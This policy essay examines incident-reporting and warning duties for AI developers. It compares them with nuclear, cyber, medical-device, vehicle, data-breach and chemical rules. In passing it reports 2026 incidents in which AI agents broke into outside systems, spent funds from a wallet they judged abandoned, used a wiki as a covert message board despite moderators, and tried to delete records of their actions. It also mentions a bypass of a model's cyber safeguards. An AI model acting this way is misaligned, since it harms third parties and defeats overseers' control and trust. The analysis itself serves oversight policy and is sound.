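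These rules do little for rejected applicants. A deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and must explain certain decisions on request. But the Act doesn't require anyone to notify the two hundred people whom the software wrongly marked down in January. EU data-protection law requires a company to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk, but that duty doesn't cover biased scores.

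### No notice to customers or victims in the American frontier laws

The reporting sections of the California, New York and Illinois laws do not list customers, downstream developers or victims as recipients. If a model were attacking a hospital's network, the developer could give its 24-hour notice by calling the police and leave them to call the hospital. Other law might still require a direct warning. For example, state data-breach laws cover stolen personal information, and a court could find a developer negligent for staying silent while a customer was in danger.

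Officials in California and Illinois may share an incident report with certain bodies, but none of these are companies, so it is also unclear how far either state could pass on a warning. Officials could probably issue a general warning without releasing the report, but they would have to work out how much they could say. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have clear power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public, because one software flaw may affect many organisations that don't know about each other.

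### Customers whom nobody has listed

Colorado's old law required developers to warn only "known" deployers, which gave developers a reason to keep poor records. Suppliers to the American nuclear industry must record who bought each safety-related part and keep that record for ten years after delivery, and must keep copies of their warnings for five, according to CustomsMobile's *Maintenance and inspection of records*. An AI law could remedy the problem by adopting the first rule almost word for word.

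A seller's list of buyers is less useful when it sells through resellers, because the list names the resellers instead of their customers. Resellers guard their customer lists, partly because they fear the manufacturer will sell to their customers directly. Article 20 of the AI Act requires notice to distributors, and to deployers "where applicable", so a provider could argue that notifying the distributor was enough. The Act doesn't expressly require the distributor to forward the notice. A seller can use its contracts to require resellers to forward warnings within a day, or it can collect an emergency contact address from every customer when they activate the software.

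Users of downloadable models are much harder to warn. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, adapt them and pass them on under another name, and the adapted versions often keep the original's flaws. The developer can put a warning on the download page, and the hosting site could message the accounts that downloaded the model, but neither would reach a firm that got its copy from a contractor. The AI Act makes this worse by exempting developers of many open models from the duty to give documentation to companies that build on them, unless the model is one of the largest.

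A developer that keeps its model on its own or a partner's servers can protect even customers who never read a warning, because it can disable or change the model for everyone, which it could not do if people had already downloaded it. In June 2026 Amazon found a way round the safeguards against cyberattacks in Fable, an Anthropic model. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government then imposed export controls on Fable and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

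It was also a drastic remedy. A hospital that relied on either model for ordinary work lost access to it for two weeks because of a flaw in safeguards against hacking. A warning lets each deployer decide whether to stop using the model. This is better when the danger depends on how the deployer uses it, but worse when the danger is to other people.

### What nuclear suppliers must tell their purchasers

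The nuclear record-keeping rule is in Part 21 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, which covers defects in plants and in the parts suppliers sell to them. Part 21 dates from 1977, but until 1991 the Commission set no time limit for suppliers to pass information to purchasers, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991).

Under Part 21, a "deviation" is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents, such as a valve that closes more slowly than it should. A deviation may be harmless, so somebody has to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. The supplier may be unable to do this because it doesn't know what the valve does in a particular plant. eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* requires a supplier that decides it lacks the capability to evaluate a deviation to inform the purchasers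 or affected plants within five working days of that decision, so that they can evaluate it themselves.

If the supplier can evaluate the deviation, it has up to 60 days from discovery to do so. If it needs longer, it must send the Commission an interim report within those 60 days that describes the problem and says when the evaluation will be finished. Once the supplier has confirmed a defect, it must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person has two days to notify the Commission and 30 days to send a written report.

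Oddly, these limits set a deadline for warning customers only when the supplier cannot evaluate the problem itself. Suppose the hiring software were a nuclear part, and the seller discovered the odd scores on Monday 1 March 2027. If it decided on Wednesday that it could not evaluate them, it would have to tell its customers by Wednesday 10 March. If it could evaluate them and took all the time allowed, it would finish on 30 April, tell a director by 7 May and notify the Commission by 9 May, 69 days after the discovery and about two months after customers would have heard in the first case. The written report must state what advice the supplier has given or will give purchasers, and how many of the parts are in use and where, but the rule sets no deadline for telling purchasers in this second case.

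This makes some sense, because a supplier that can investigate may find that nothing is wrong and save a hundred plants the trouble. But software customers can often protect themselves with little effort while the seller investigates, by reading the rejected applications or going back to last month's version. An AI rule should require an early warning in both cases.

The other difficulty in copying Part 21 is that it assumes purchasers know more than the supplier about how the part is used. A nuclear plant employs engineers who can assess a slow valve. A supermarket can tell the seller which jobs it filled, but it usually cannot find out why a language model marks down applicants with long careers. The model's developer has that expertise, so a version of Part 21 for AI would need to send the unanswered question to the developer as well as to the customers.

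Two smaller provisions would transfer easily to AI. A company need not notify the Commission if its responsible officer actually knows that someone else has already done so in writing, which would prevent multiple sellers from filing duplicate reports about the same model. Suppliers the rule doesn't cover may still report a suspected defect and have their identity withheld, as far as the law allows, according to eCFR. That might help a small firm whose whole product depends on an AI laboratory.

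### Users and component makers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, requires manufacturers to report problems up the supply chain, which the AI Act does not. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, including the volunteers behind an open-source library. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation. The component's maker can then fix the vulnerability for its other users.

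Article 14 covers vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Under Article 14(8), it must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, what happened and how they can protect themselves. Article 14(8) sets no deadline in hours, but if the manufacturer fails to inform users in time, the national cyber response team may do so instead. The law as adopted set 11 September 2026 as the start date for Article 14 and 11 December 2027 for most of its other provisions.

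This arrangement also reasonably addresses the worry that a warning will help attackers. The Act requires manufacturers to warn users once a vulnerability is being actively exploited or a severe incident has occurred. By then, at least some attackers already know about the weakness, and silence mostly protects them. For other vulnerabilities, the manufacturer generally publishes the details after releasing a fix, and it may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix.

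The same distinction works for AI. If a phrase that defeats a model's safeguards is spreading on a forum, deployers need to know today. If only one researcher has found it, the developer should hear first, and deployers can be told to switch off a feature without learning the phrase. Warnings about bias seldom need to be secret. Applicants who read one about the hiring software could, at most, leave their graduation dates off their CVs.

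The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so it would not itself require a warning about the age gap. It usually covers downloadable software that a company sells in Europe, but it may not cover a model offered only as an online service, unless the model forms part of a product. A legislature would therefore have to copy the Act's structure into AI law.

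### Reporting flaws that several models share

Software companies customarily warned each other about flaws long before the law required it. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the flaw and only then publishes. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* applies this practice to flaws the company finds in other people's software. Its staff check whether OpenAI uses the affected product. In some circumstances, OpenAI may pass the information to national cyber response teams or to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without the maker's consent.

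The custom works less well for AI models because models from different companies may share a flaw. A prompt that gets around one model's safeguards often works on a competitor's. A researcher who finds a prompt that works on four companies' models has to look up each company's reporting address, fill in its form and check whether its terms of service forbid such testing.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for these cases. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared coordination centre would send each report to every developer and other organisation that the flaw might affect.

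The centre is the most useful part of the proposal and the hardest to run. It would hold details of unrepaired flaws in the world's main AI models, which any intelligence service would want to see. It would also have to decide when to publish a flaw that one developer had repaired in a week and another had done nothing about for three months. Cyber response teams already handle both problems imperfectly for ordinary software, so these problems are not good reasons to leave every researcher to send four separate emails.

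A common measure of severity would also help developers that receive many reports decide which to read first. Kahn and Forlini report that Anthropic agreed, as part of the settlement over Fable, to help build a shared scale for grading ways around a model's safeguards. But the episode may have discouraged some reports, because a company that finds a flaw in a partner's model now knows that reporting it could mean losing access to that model for two weeks.

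### What competing laboratories may tell each other

The main channel for warnings among the largest American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 it announced that all its members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers weaknesses such as ways around safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and new capabilities that could be dangerous. It focuses on risks to public safety and national security, including biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

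An age gap in hiring software is outside that focus. The Forum also doesn't include the ten sellers in the example or the universities whose researchers find many of the flaws. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a member that keeps an embarrassing failure to itself faces no public penalty.

Competition law limits these exchanges less than companies sometimes suggest. American and EU law both forbid competitors to agree on prices or divide up customers, and exchanging commercially sensitive plans can also break the law. Sharing technical facts about a danger carries much less legal risk. One laboratory can tell another that a certain prompt makes both their models explain how to grow a pathogen, but it should leave out its next model's release date and price. An agreement that neither company will release a model until both have repaired the flaw is riskier, because it restricts competition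 even if the motive is safety. A company should take legal advice before signing one.

US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 statute exempts much of that sharing from antitrust law. The statute lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily, so companies should check that it is in force before relying on it. Because it was written for cyber threats, it might not cover an exchange of information about a model that deceives its developer. A narrow exemption for AI safety information would remove that doubt.

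Outside testers can sometimes see a shared problem before any laboratory does. OpenAI (2026) describes how Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in on 29 July 2026 and also told other laboratories about related incidents in the same environment. A laboratory that looked only at its own model might have concluded that the model was at fault.

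### How soon outsiders heard in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 provide a small and rather discouraging record of how long such warnings take without a deadline.

| Who needed to know | What happened | When they heard | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, maker of the Artifactory software | OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in it on 26 June | By 8 July, at most 12 days later | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | The agents broke into its servers on 11 July | 20 or 21 July, 9 or 10 days later | OpenAI |
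| OpenAI | The UK AI Security Institute detected models leaving its test network on 28 July | 3 August, 6 days later | The institute |
| Services Australia | An OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal on 19 June | 11 September, 84 days later, when staff first saw an email sent the day before | OpenAI |

OpenAI's warning to JFrog was the most useful to other companies, because the flaw was in software that many of them run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had used the flaw to gain administrator access to the system that supplies software packages to OpenAI's test environments. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and told JFrog within three days. Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act will require this kind of notice.

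Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. By the time it published a notice on 16 July, it had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company would contact any affected partners and customers directly "as required". They were two steps away from the laboratory whose agents had caused the breach, and had to wait for Hugging Face to work out what the agents had taken.

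OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, while investigating a break-in on its own systems, it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same, and it made its role public the next day.

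A 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have made no difference here, since OpenAI acted within about a day of making the connection. The nine days passed before detection. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, if it had been running on those tests. A warning then could have prevented the breach.

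Others waited longer to be notified. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a September statement in which OpenAI said it was "continuing to notify parties" that its models had affected in less significant ways. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing cases in order of the type and severity of their effect on third parties. This order makes sense with billions of test runs to search, but it leaves the least affected people unaware for months, and a company's first estimate of severity can be wrong.

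The moderators of the German wiki had to deal with OpenAI's agents on their own. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the site as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. When the moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. A regulator may therefore have known about the agents before the public did, but a report to the Commission does not help volunteers who are trying to clean up a website.

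OpenAI explained that it had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security matter and had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as a research question. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real. It is still a poor basis for deciding whom to warn, because the moderators needed to know who was editing their site, whichever team at OpenAI was responsible for the problem.

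A developer may sometimes be unable to identify the person it needs to warn. On 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to finish a task, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI discovered this in September. Because a wallet's address doesn't reveal its owner, public disclosure is the best available substitute for direct notice, if it includes enough detail for the owner to recognise the wallet.

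OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for publishing incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally including those that involve third parties, go on a slower track. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. A private message to the victim should have the shortest deadline of all, because the good reasons for not rushing to publish an unrepaired weakness don't apply to it.

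## Choosing a deadline and a threshold: the record of older reporting regimes

OpenAI can quickly change the publishing deadlines it set for its own staff, but a legislator has to choose deadlines and thresholds that will bind companies of every size for years. The AI laws are too new to show which ones work. Other industries have had reporting deadlines since the 1970s, and in a few of them researchers and auditors have checked whether companies report on time and whether the reports prevent harm.

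### Deadlines in other industries

| Regime and legal source | Covers | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection: GDPR, Article 33 | Incidents | 72 hours | Further details in phases |
| EU network security: NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Incidents, including some that could have caused severe disruption | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month later |
| EU product security: Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Defects that attackers are exploiting; incidents | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix for a defect, or a month after the second report for an incident |
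| US critical infrastructure: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Prompt updates |
| US listed companies: Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Incidents | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | Amendment with missing details |
| US medical devices: 21 CFR Part 803 | Incidents; some defects | 30 days; 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action | 30 days for new information |
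| EU medical devices: Regulation 2017/745, Article 87 | Incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, by severity | Final report |
| US vehicles with automated driving: Standing General Order 2021-01, as amended in 2025 | Incidents | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some others | Corrections and new facts |
| US consumer products: Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Defects and risks | 24 hours after obtaining reportable information | Fuller report |
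| US chemicals: Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Risks | 30 days; at once for emergency contamination | 30 days for new information |

Only the last two rows plainly cover a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. The AI Act's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days closely match the EU's deadlines for medical devices, which suggests that its drafters borrowed them instead of working out how long an AI investigation takes.

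Two of the rows may change or may not yet apply. The American critical-infrastructure duty starts only when the final rule from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026, so a company should confirm that the rule is in force before relying on the 72-hour deadline.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying several digital laws, separately from the changes to the AI Act. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. A single online portal would accept reports under data-protection, network-security and several other laws. The 72-hour limit remains until the European Parliament and member states adopt a change.

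### What a deadline is for

A deadline of hours is useful only if somebody can act within hours. When an AI agent is inside a hospital's network, a call in the first hour lets the hospital disconnect its machines, and the explanation can come later. A deadline of weeks gives engineers time to rerun the task and find the cause, which other developers need to know before they can check for the same fault. Over several months, a regulator can compare reports and notice, for example, that ten hiring products have shown a small gap in results between age groups since the same model update.

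A single deadline gives a legislature at most one of these benefits. American device makers have 30 days to report most events, but *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019. Thirty days should leave time for an examination, but a manufacturer can't examine a device that the hospital has thrown away.

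Staged reporting combines the deadlines. Suppose an AI law copied the NIS2 timetable, and a developer learned at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027 that its agent had broken into a hospital:

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it would tell the authorities which hospital and which model were involved, and whether the agent was still active.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it would explain how serious the break-in was and which other organisations should check their systems.
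- By 10 July, it would report the cause and the repair. If the incident was still going on, it would send a progress report and explain the cause later.

The first notice is short enough to write while engineers are still shutting the agent down. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, adds that an unaltered record can help a company show what it knew at each stage. Keeping the record unaltered matters with AI agents because some OpenAI agents tried to edit or delete records of their actions.

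Staged reporting multiplies paperwork when several authorities require reports of the same incident. A 2023 US government review found 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. A single portal like the one the Commission proposes would help more than longer deadlines, provided all the authorities accepted the same form.

A prompt report can also be misleading. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Cruise sent its one-day report and ten-day update to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, on time, but both left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

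### Late reports from device makers

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how often companies meet the American 30-day limit. They compared the date a manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the report. Their sample contained 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

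| When the report arrived | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group states in its press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total includes the reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were definitely late.

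Two-thirds of the late reports, or 400,000, took more than six months, so a tight deadline cannot be the main reason for the lateness. MedTech Dive reports that the researchers recommended more active enforcement. The FDA could start with a few companies, since three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports.

A regulator would have to be careful about which late reports it punished. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) gives one manufacturer's explanation, that its late reports came from a retrospective review of 2 million service records. If that is right, fining the company for each late report would discourage it from doing such a review again.

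Manufacturers reported at least 7% of deaths late, compared with 13% of injuries and 14% of malfunctions. They seem to report the worst events more promptly, although malfunctions can give warning before anyone dies. The researchers could not tell whether any late report had led to further harm, and they had to rely on the manufacturers' own dates.

They also could not count events that nobody reported. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, says more than 95% of the database's reports come from manufacturers, who often depend on hospitals to tell them. In surveys pooled by *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health workers had come across a harmful event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The gap is approximate because results varied widely and the two figures come from different sets of surveys.

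### Breach notices and identity theft

American breach-notice laws offer the best chance to test whether notices prevent harm, because states adopted them at different times. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to compare changes in identity theft in states that passed a law with changes in states that had not yet passed one. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009. An earlier version, with data only up to 2007, put the reduction at about 2% (Schneier, *State Data Breach Notification Laws*).

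Even a 6.1% reduction may be worthwhile. Romanosky and colleagues cite identity theft losses of $56 billion in 2005, with breaches causing up to 35% of the cases whose cause was known. If those cases cost as much as others on average, the saving would be at most about $1.2 billion a year (56 × 0.35 × 0.061).

This result is hard to rely on, partly because complaints are an imperfect measure of theft. A victim who has just received a breach notice may also be more likely to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. Telang himself has written that there is little evidence for or against the laws' effectiveness. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) quotes that judgement and treats the question as far from settled.

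The laws also differ in ways that an average hides. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* separates them by whether companies must tell a regulator as well as consumers, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a notice is due. It compares each adopting state with a weighted combination of other states that had similar trends before adoption.

This research is less useful for choosing a deadline than readers might expect from the titles. Most of the early laws required notice without unreasonable delay but set no number of days, so the estimates can't show whether 30 days works better than 90. The notices also went to people who could protect themselves by cancelling a card. A rejected job applicant has no similar way to respond, though an employer warned about its software does.

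### Crash reports on automated driving

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten days. The first data on driver assistance covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes, 273 of them involving Teslas.

Those numbers did not show that Teslas were more dangerous. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learned of a crash only when a customer complained. NHTSA also did not know how far each company's cars had driven with the system on. An AI developer that monitors every conversation would likewise report more incidents than one that keeps few logs, and ranking the two by number of reports would put them in the wrong order.

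California also collects the distance that companies' test vehicles drive, so researchers can calculate a rate of crashes per mile. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's mandatory collision reports with a database of AI incidents drawn from the media. The database contained only 75 incidents involving automated vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, and none in 57% of months. Its reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models cannot recover the level of risk from such data without expert judgement. An AI law could allow regulators to calculate a rate of incidents by requiring each report to state roughly how many decisions or tasks the system handles in a month.

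NHTSA relaxed its order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they no longer report a crash involving driver assistance if its only sign of severity was that a vehicle needed towing. The Transportation Department wanted to cut unnecessary and duplicate reporting and focus on the most important safety information. The longer deadline is defensible, since a crash is usually over before anyone writes the report and an investigator loses little by waiting a few days. The narrower trigger does more harm, because minor crashes can reveal a fault before it kills someone.

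The change to a five-day deadline did not solve late reporting. Two months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why many of Tesla's reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Reporting known risks: the US chemicals rule

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act is the closest precedent for a duty to report known AI risks. Since 1977 it has applied to companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals. They must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless they know the agency already has that information.

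Information can trigger the duty to report even if nobody has been harmed. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that information can reasonably support a conclusion well before it proves one, and that preliminary results count. A company weighs how serious the effect is against how likely it is to occur. For cancer or birth defects, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure. Milder effects are reportable only if people could be exposed to significant amounts.

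Companies that must report chemical risks to EPA "immediately" have always had more than a day to report an ordinary test result. According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the agency extended the limit from 15 working days to 30 calendar days in 2003, after comments from industry. This gave companies about nine more days. For contamination, EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* requires a company to telephone at once about an emergency but allows 90 days to report contamination that is not urgent.

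If this rule had applied to the hiring software, the seller would have had 30 days to report the eight-point age gap it found in its January test. The state would have known about the gap before the product went on sale in March. Under Colorado's 2024 law, the seller could have waited until it had evidence that applicants had lost jobs.

The rule is also fairly cheap. EPA expects about 552 notices a year from some 35 companies, at roughly 50 hours and $5,000 per notice. Its staff spend about seven hours on each. They screen the results, decide which chemicals need a closer look and refer some cases to other agencies. Many companies have told EPA that their findings led them to warn workers and customers, change labels or stop production, though the agency does not say how often.

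#### The amnesty of 1991

Much went unreported in the rule's first fourteen years. EPA found that some companies had been "wrongly discounting" serious results. After seeing tumours in an animal study, these companies would weigh them against everything else they knew about the chemical and decide the overall risk was too low to report. Companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law and that its penalties were so high that nobody dared search old files.

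EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered an amnesty in February 1991. A company that registered by May agreed to audit its files and pay a fixed penalty for each unreported study it handed over. The penalty was $15,000 if the study involved effects in humans and $6,000 otherwise, up to $1 million in total. A company with only animal studies to report would reach that cap at about 167 and pay nothing for the rest. It still had to accept that each late study was a violation, and it could face full penalties for any reportable study it held back.

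The first deadline for handing over the studies was in October. EPA then allowed extensions for companies with large archives, but encouraged them to send studies as they found them. By 1996 it had settled with 123 companies, which had submitted more than 10,000 studies by the usual count. EPA has received 25,222 notices since 1977, including those from the amnesty. If each study counted as one notice, the amnesty produced about two-fifths of the total.

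A later case followed the same pattern. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, Hewlett-Packard agreed to audit its facilities after a 1998 complaint, in return for a $600,000 cap on further penalties. The audit produced nine reports of substantial risk, and EPA thought each would otherwise have led to a million-dollar case.

The amnesty did not end concealment. EPA alleged that DuPont had known since 1981 that a chemical used to make Teflon could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby, and had not reported it. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005) set out a settlement of $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million for environmental projects, which was large by EPA's standards but small for DuPont.

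EPA has not always made good use of the reports it receives, either. It published 481 of them in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one between January 2019 and November 2021, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). Even EPA's own staff had trouble getting access to the rest. EPA now describes an online database as its main way of publishing the reports. A legislature that copies the duty should therefore also set a date for publishing the reports and pay for somebody to read them.

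### How low to set the threshold

Agencies complain that a low threshold will bring them more reports than they can handle. European data protection law comes closest to proving them right, because it requires companies to report any breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, up 22% on the year before. In Ireland, half of the 7,781 valid notices in 2024 concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

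The UK's regulator received about 14,000 notices in its first year under the same rules and closed more than 12,000 of them. It required the organisation to act in about 17.5% of the closed cases, and fewer than 0.5% ended in an improvement plan or a fine. The regulator probably spent a lot of time on notices it didn't need to receive, though some of those that required no action may still have helped, since a company that has to describe a breach to a regulator will often repair it first.

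The chemicals rule has a low threshold too, but it produces only about two notices per working day, mostly because few companies test chemicals, while almost every organisation in Europe holds personal data. Frontier developers are fewer still, so a state could require them to report every near miss without needing a large office, at least if it defined a near miss narrowly enough to exclude routine cheating on tests. A low threshold for every employer that uses hiring software would produce a number of reports much closer to that under the European data rule.

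A high threshold, like the one in the frontier laws, mostly produces reports of harm that is already public, and it misses harm spread across small incidents. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared California's law with the EU AI Act and found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

Periodic summaries are a good compromise for minor events. A developer could report serious incidents one by one and send the state a quarterly count of the rest, sorted by type and model version. Arnold and Llerena favour more periodic reporting, partly because of METR's argument that it removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

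Summaries need to be public, though. For about twenty years, the FDA let some device makers file summaries of familiar problems outside its public database, so surgeons who looked up a device there saw only part of its record. After journalists revealed the practice in 2019, the agency released records of 5.7 million incidents.

A regulator that receives too many minor reports to read can study a random sample closely and leave the rest to software. It can also sample a developer's alerts to look for incidents the developer never reported. Suppose 5% of the developer's serious alerts describe unreported incidents. An auditor who checks 60 serious alerts at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such incident (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), whether the developer has logged 5,000 alerts or 5 million. If only one alert in 200 describes an unreported incident, the auditor needs to check about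 600 for the same chance. That is still a modest job, but the auditor needs a legal right to see the log.

### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A company that does no testing has no test results to report under section 8(e). EPA says companies do not have to search for information, although negligence or deliberate avoidance is no excuse for failing to report. Nearly all the notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests.

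Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that environmental laws encourage companies to stay ignorant of the harm they may be doing. The laws seldom require companies to assess that harm, and they impose more regulation on those that do. Evidence on chemicals fits this argument. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Chemical Regulation* that companies generally do not test new chemicals voluntarily. The Environmental Defense Fund later examined 69 notices for new chemicals and found that only 17 included any health or safety study.

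This evidence doesn't prove that the reporting duty caused companies to test less. A long-term animal study can take years and cost millions of dollars, which is reason enough to avoid one. Separating the two causes would require comparing how much companies tested before and after the duty began, but nobody had collected those figures before it started.

Environmental audits provide some evidence that fear of disclosure does not deter many companies from looking for problems. In 1986 EPA decided not to demand companies' audit reports routinely, because it thought doing so would reduce the number and quality of audits. By August 1999, 24 states had gone further and shielded audits from disclosure, penalties or both. *Environmental Auditing Since EPA's 1986 Audit Policy* (Frey and Johnson, 2000) cites a study for the National Conference of State Legislatures which found that these laws had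 no impact on how much companies audited themselves or disclosed. If fear of disclosure had been preventing many audits, these laws should have increased auditing.

AI might turn out differently because many of its tests take little effort. A seller that already has its applicants' results can check them for an age gap in an afternoon. When a test takes almost no effort, fear of having to report the result has more influence on the decision to run it.

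The best answer is to require a minimum amount of testing. Arnold and Llerena argue that, for frontier models, if a duty to report applies only to what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. For hiring software, the law could require a quarterly comparison of selection rates by age, sex and race once each group has a few hundred applicants. A seller could then no longer avoid a finding by testing 50 people at a time.

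The chemicals law shows how such a requirement can fail. It has always let EPA order tests, but the agency had to justify them chemical by chemical, and Congress did not make testing orders easier until 2016. GAO's *Toxic Substances* found that EPA took an average of 7.7 years from recommending a test to evaluating the results. Developers often replace an AI model much sooner than that, so an AI law should set the basic tests in the statute or in one general rule, and let the regulator order extra tests for unusual systems.

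### 72 hours, 15 days or 90 days

No study shows that 72 hours works better than 48 or 96. Legislatures seem to have settled on it by copying one another. The other numbers have no better foundation, so a legislator has to match each deadline to what the recipient can do with the report. On the evidence from older regimes, these would be reasonable limits for AI:

| Event | First notice | Fuller account |
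|---|---|---|
| A model is attacking someone or operating outside its developer's control | At once, and within 24 hours | 72 hours, then a month for the cause |
| Someone has stolen a model's weights, or an AI agent's break-in has ended | 72 hours | One month |
| An AI system may have contributed to a death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, with the root cause to follow |
| Software has probably discriminated | 15 days | 90 days |
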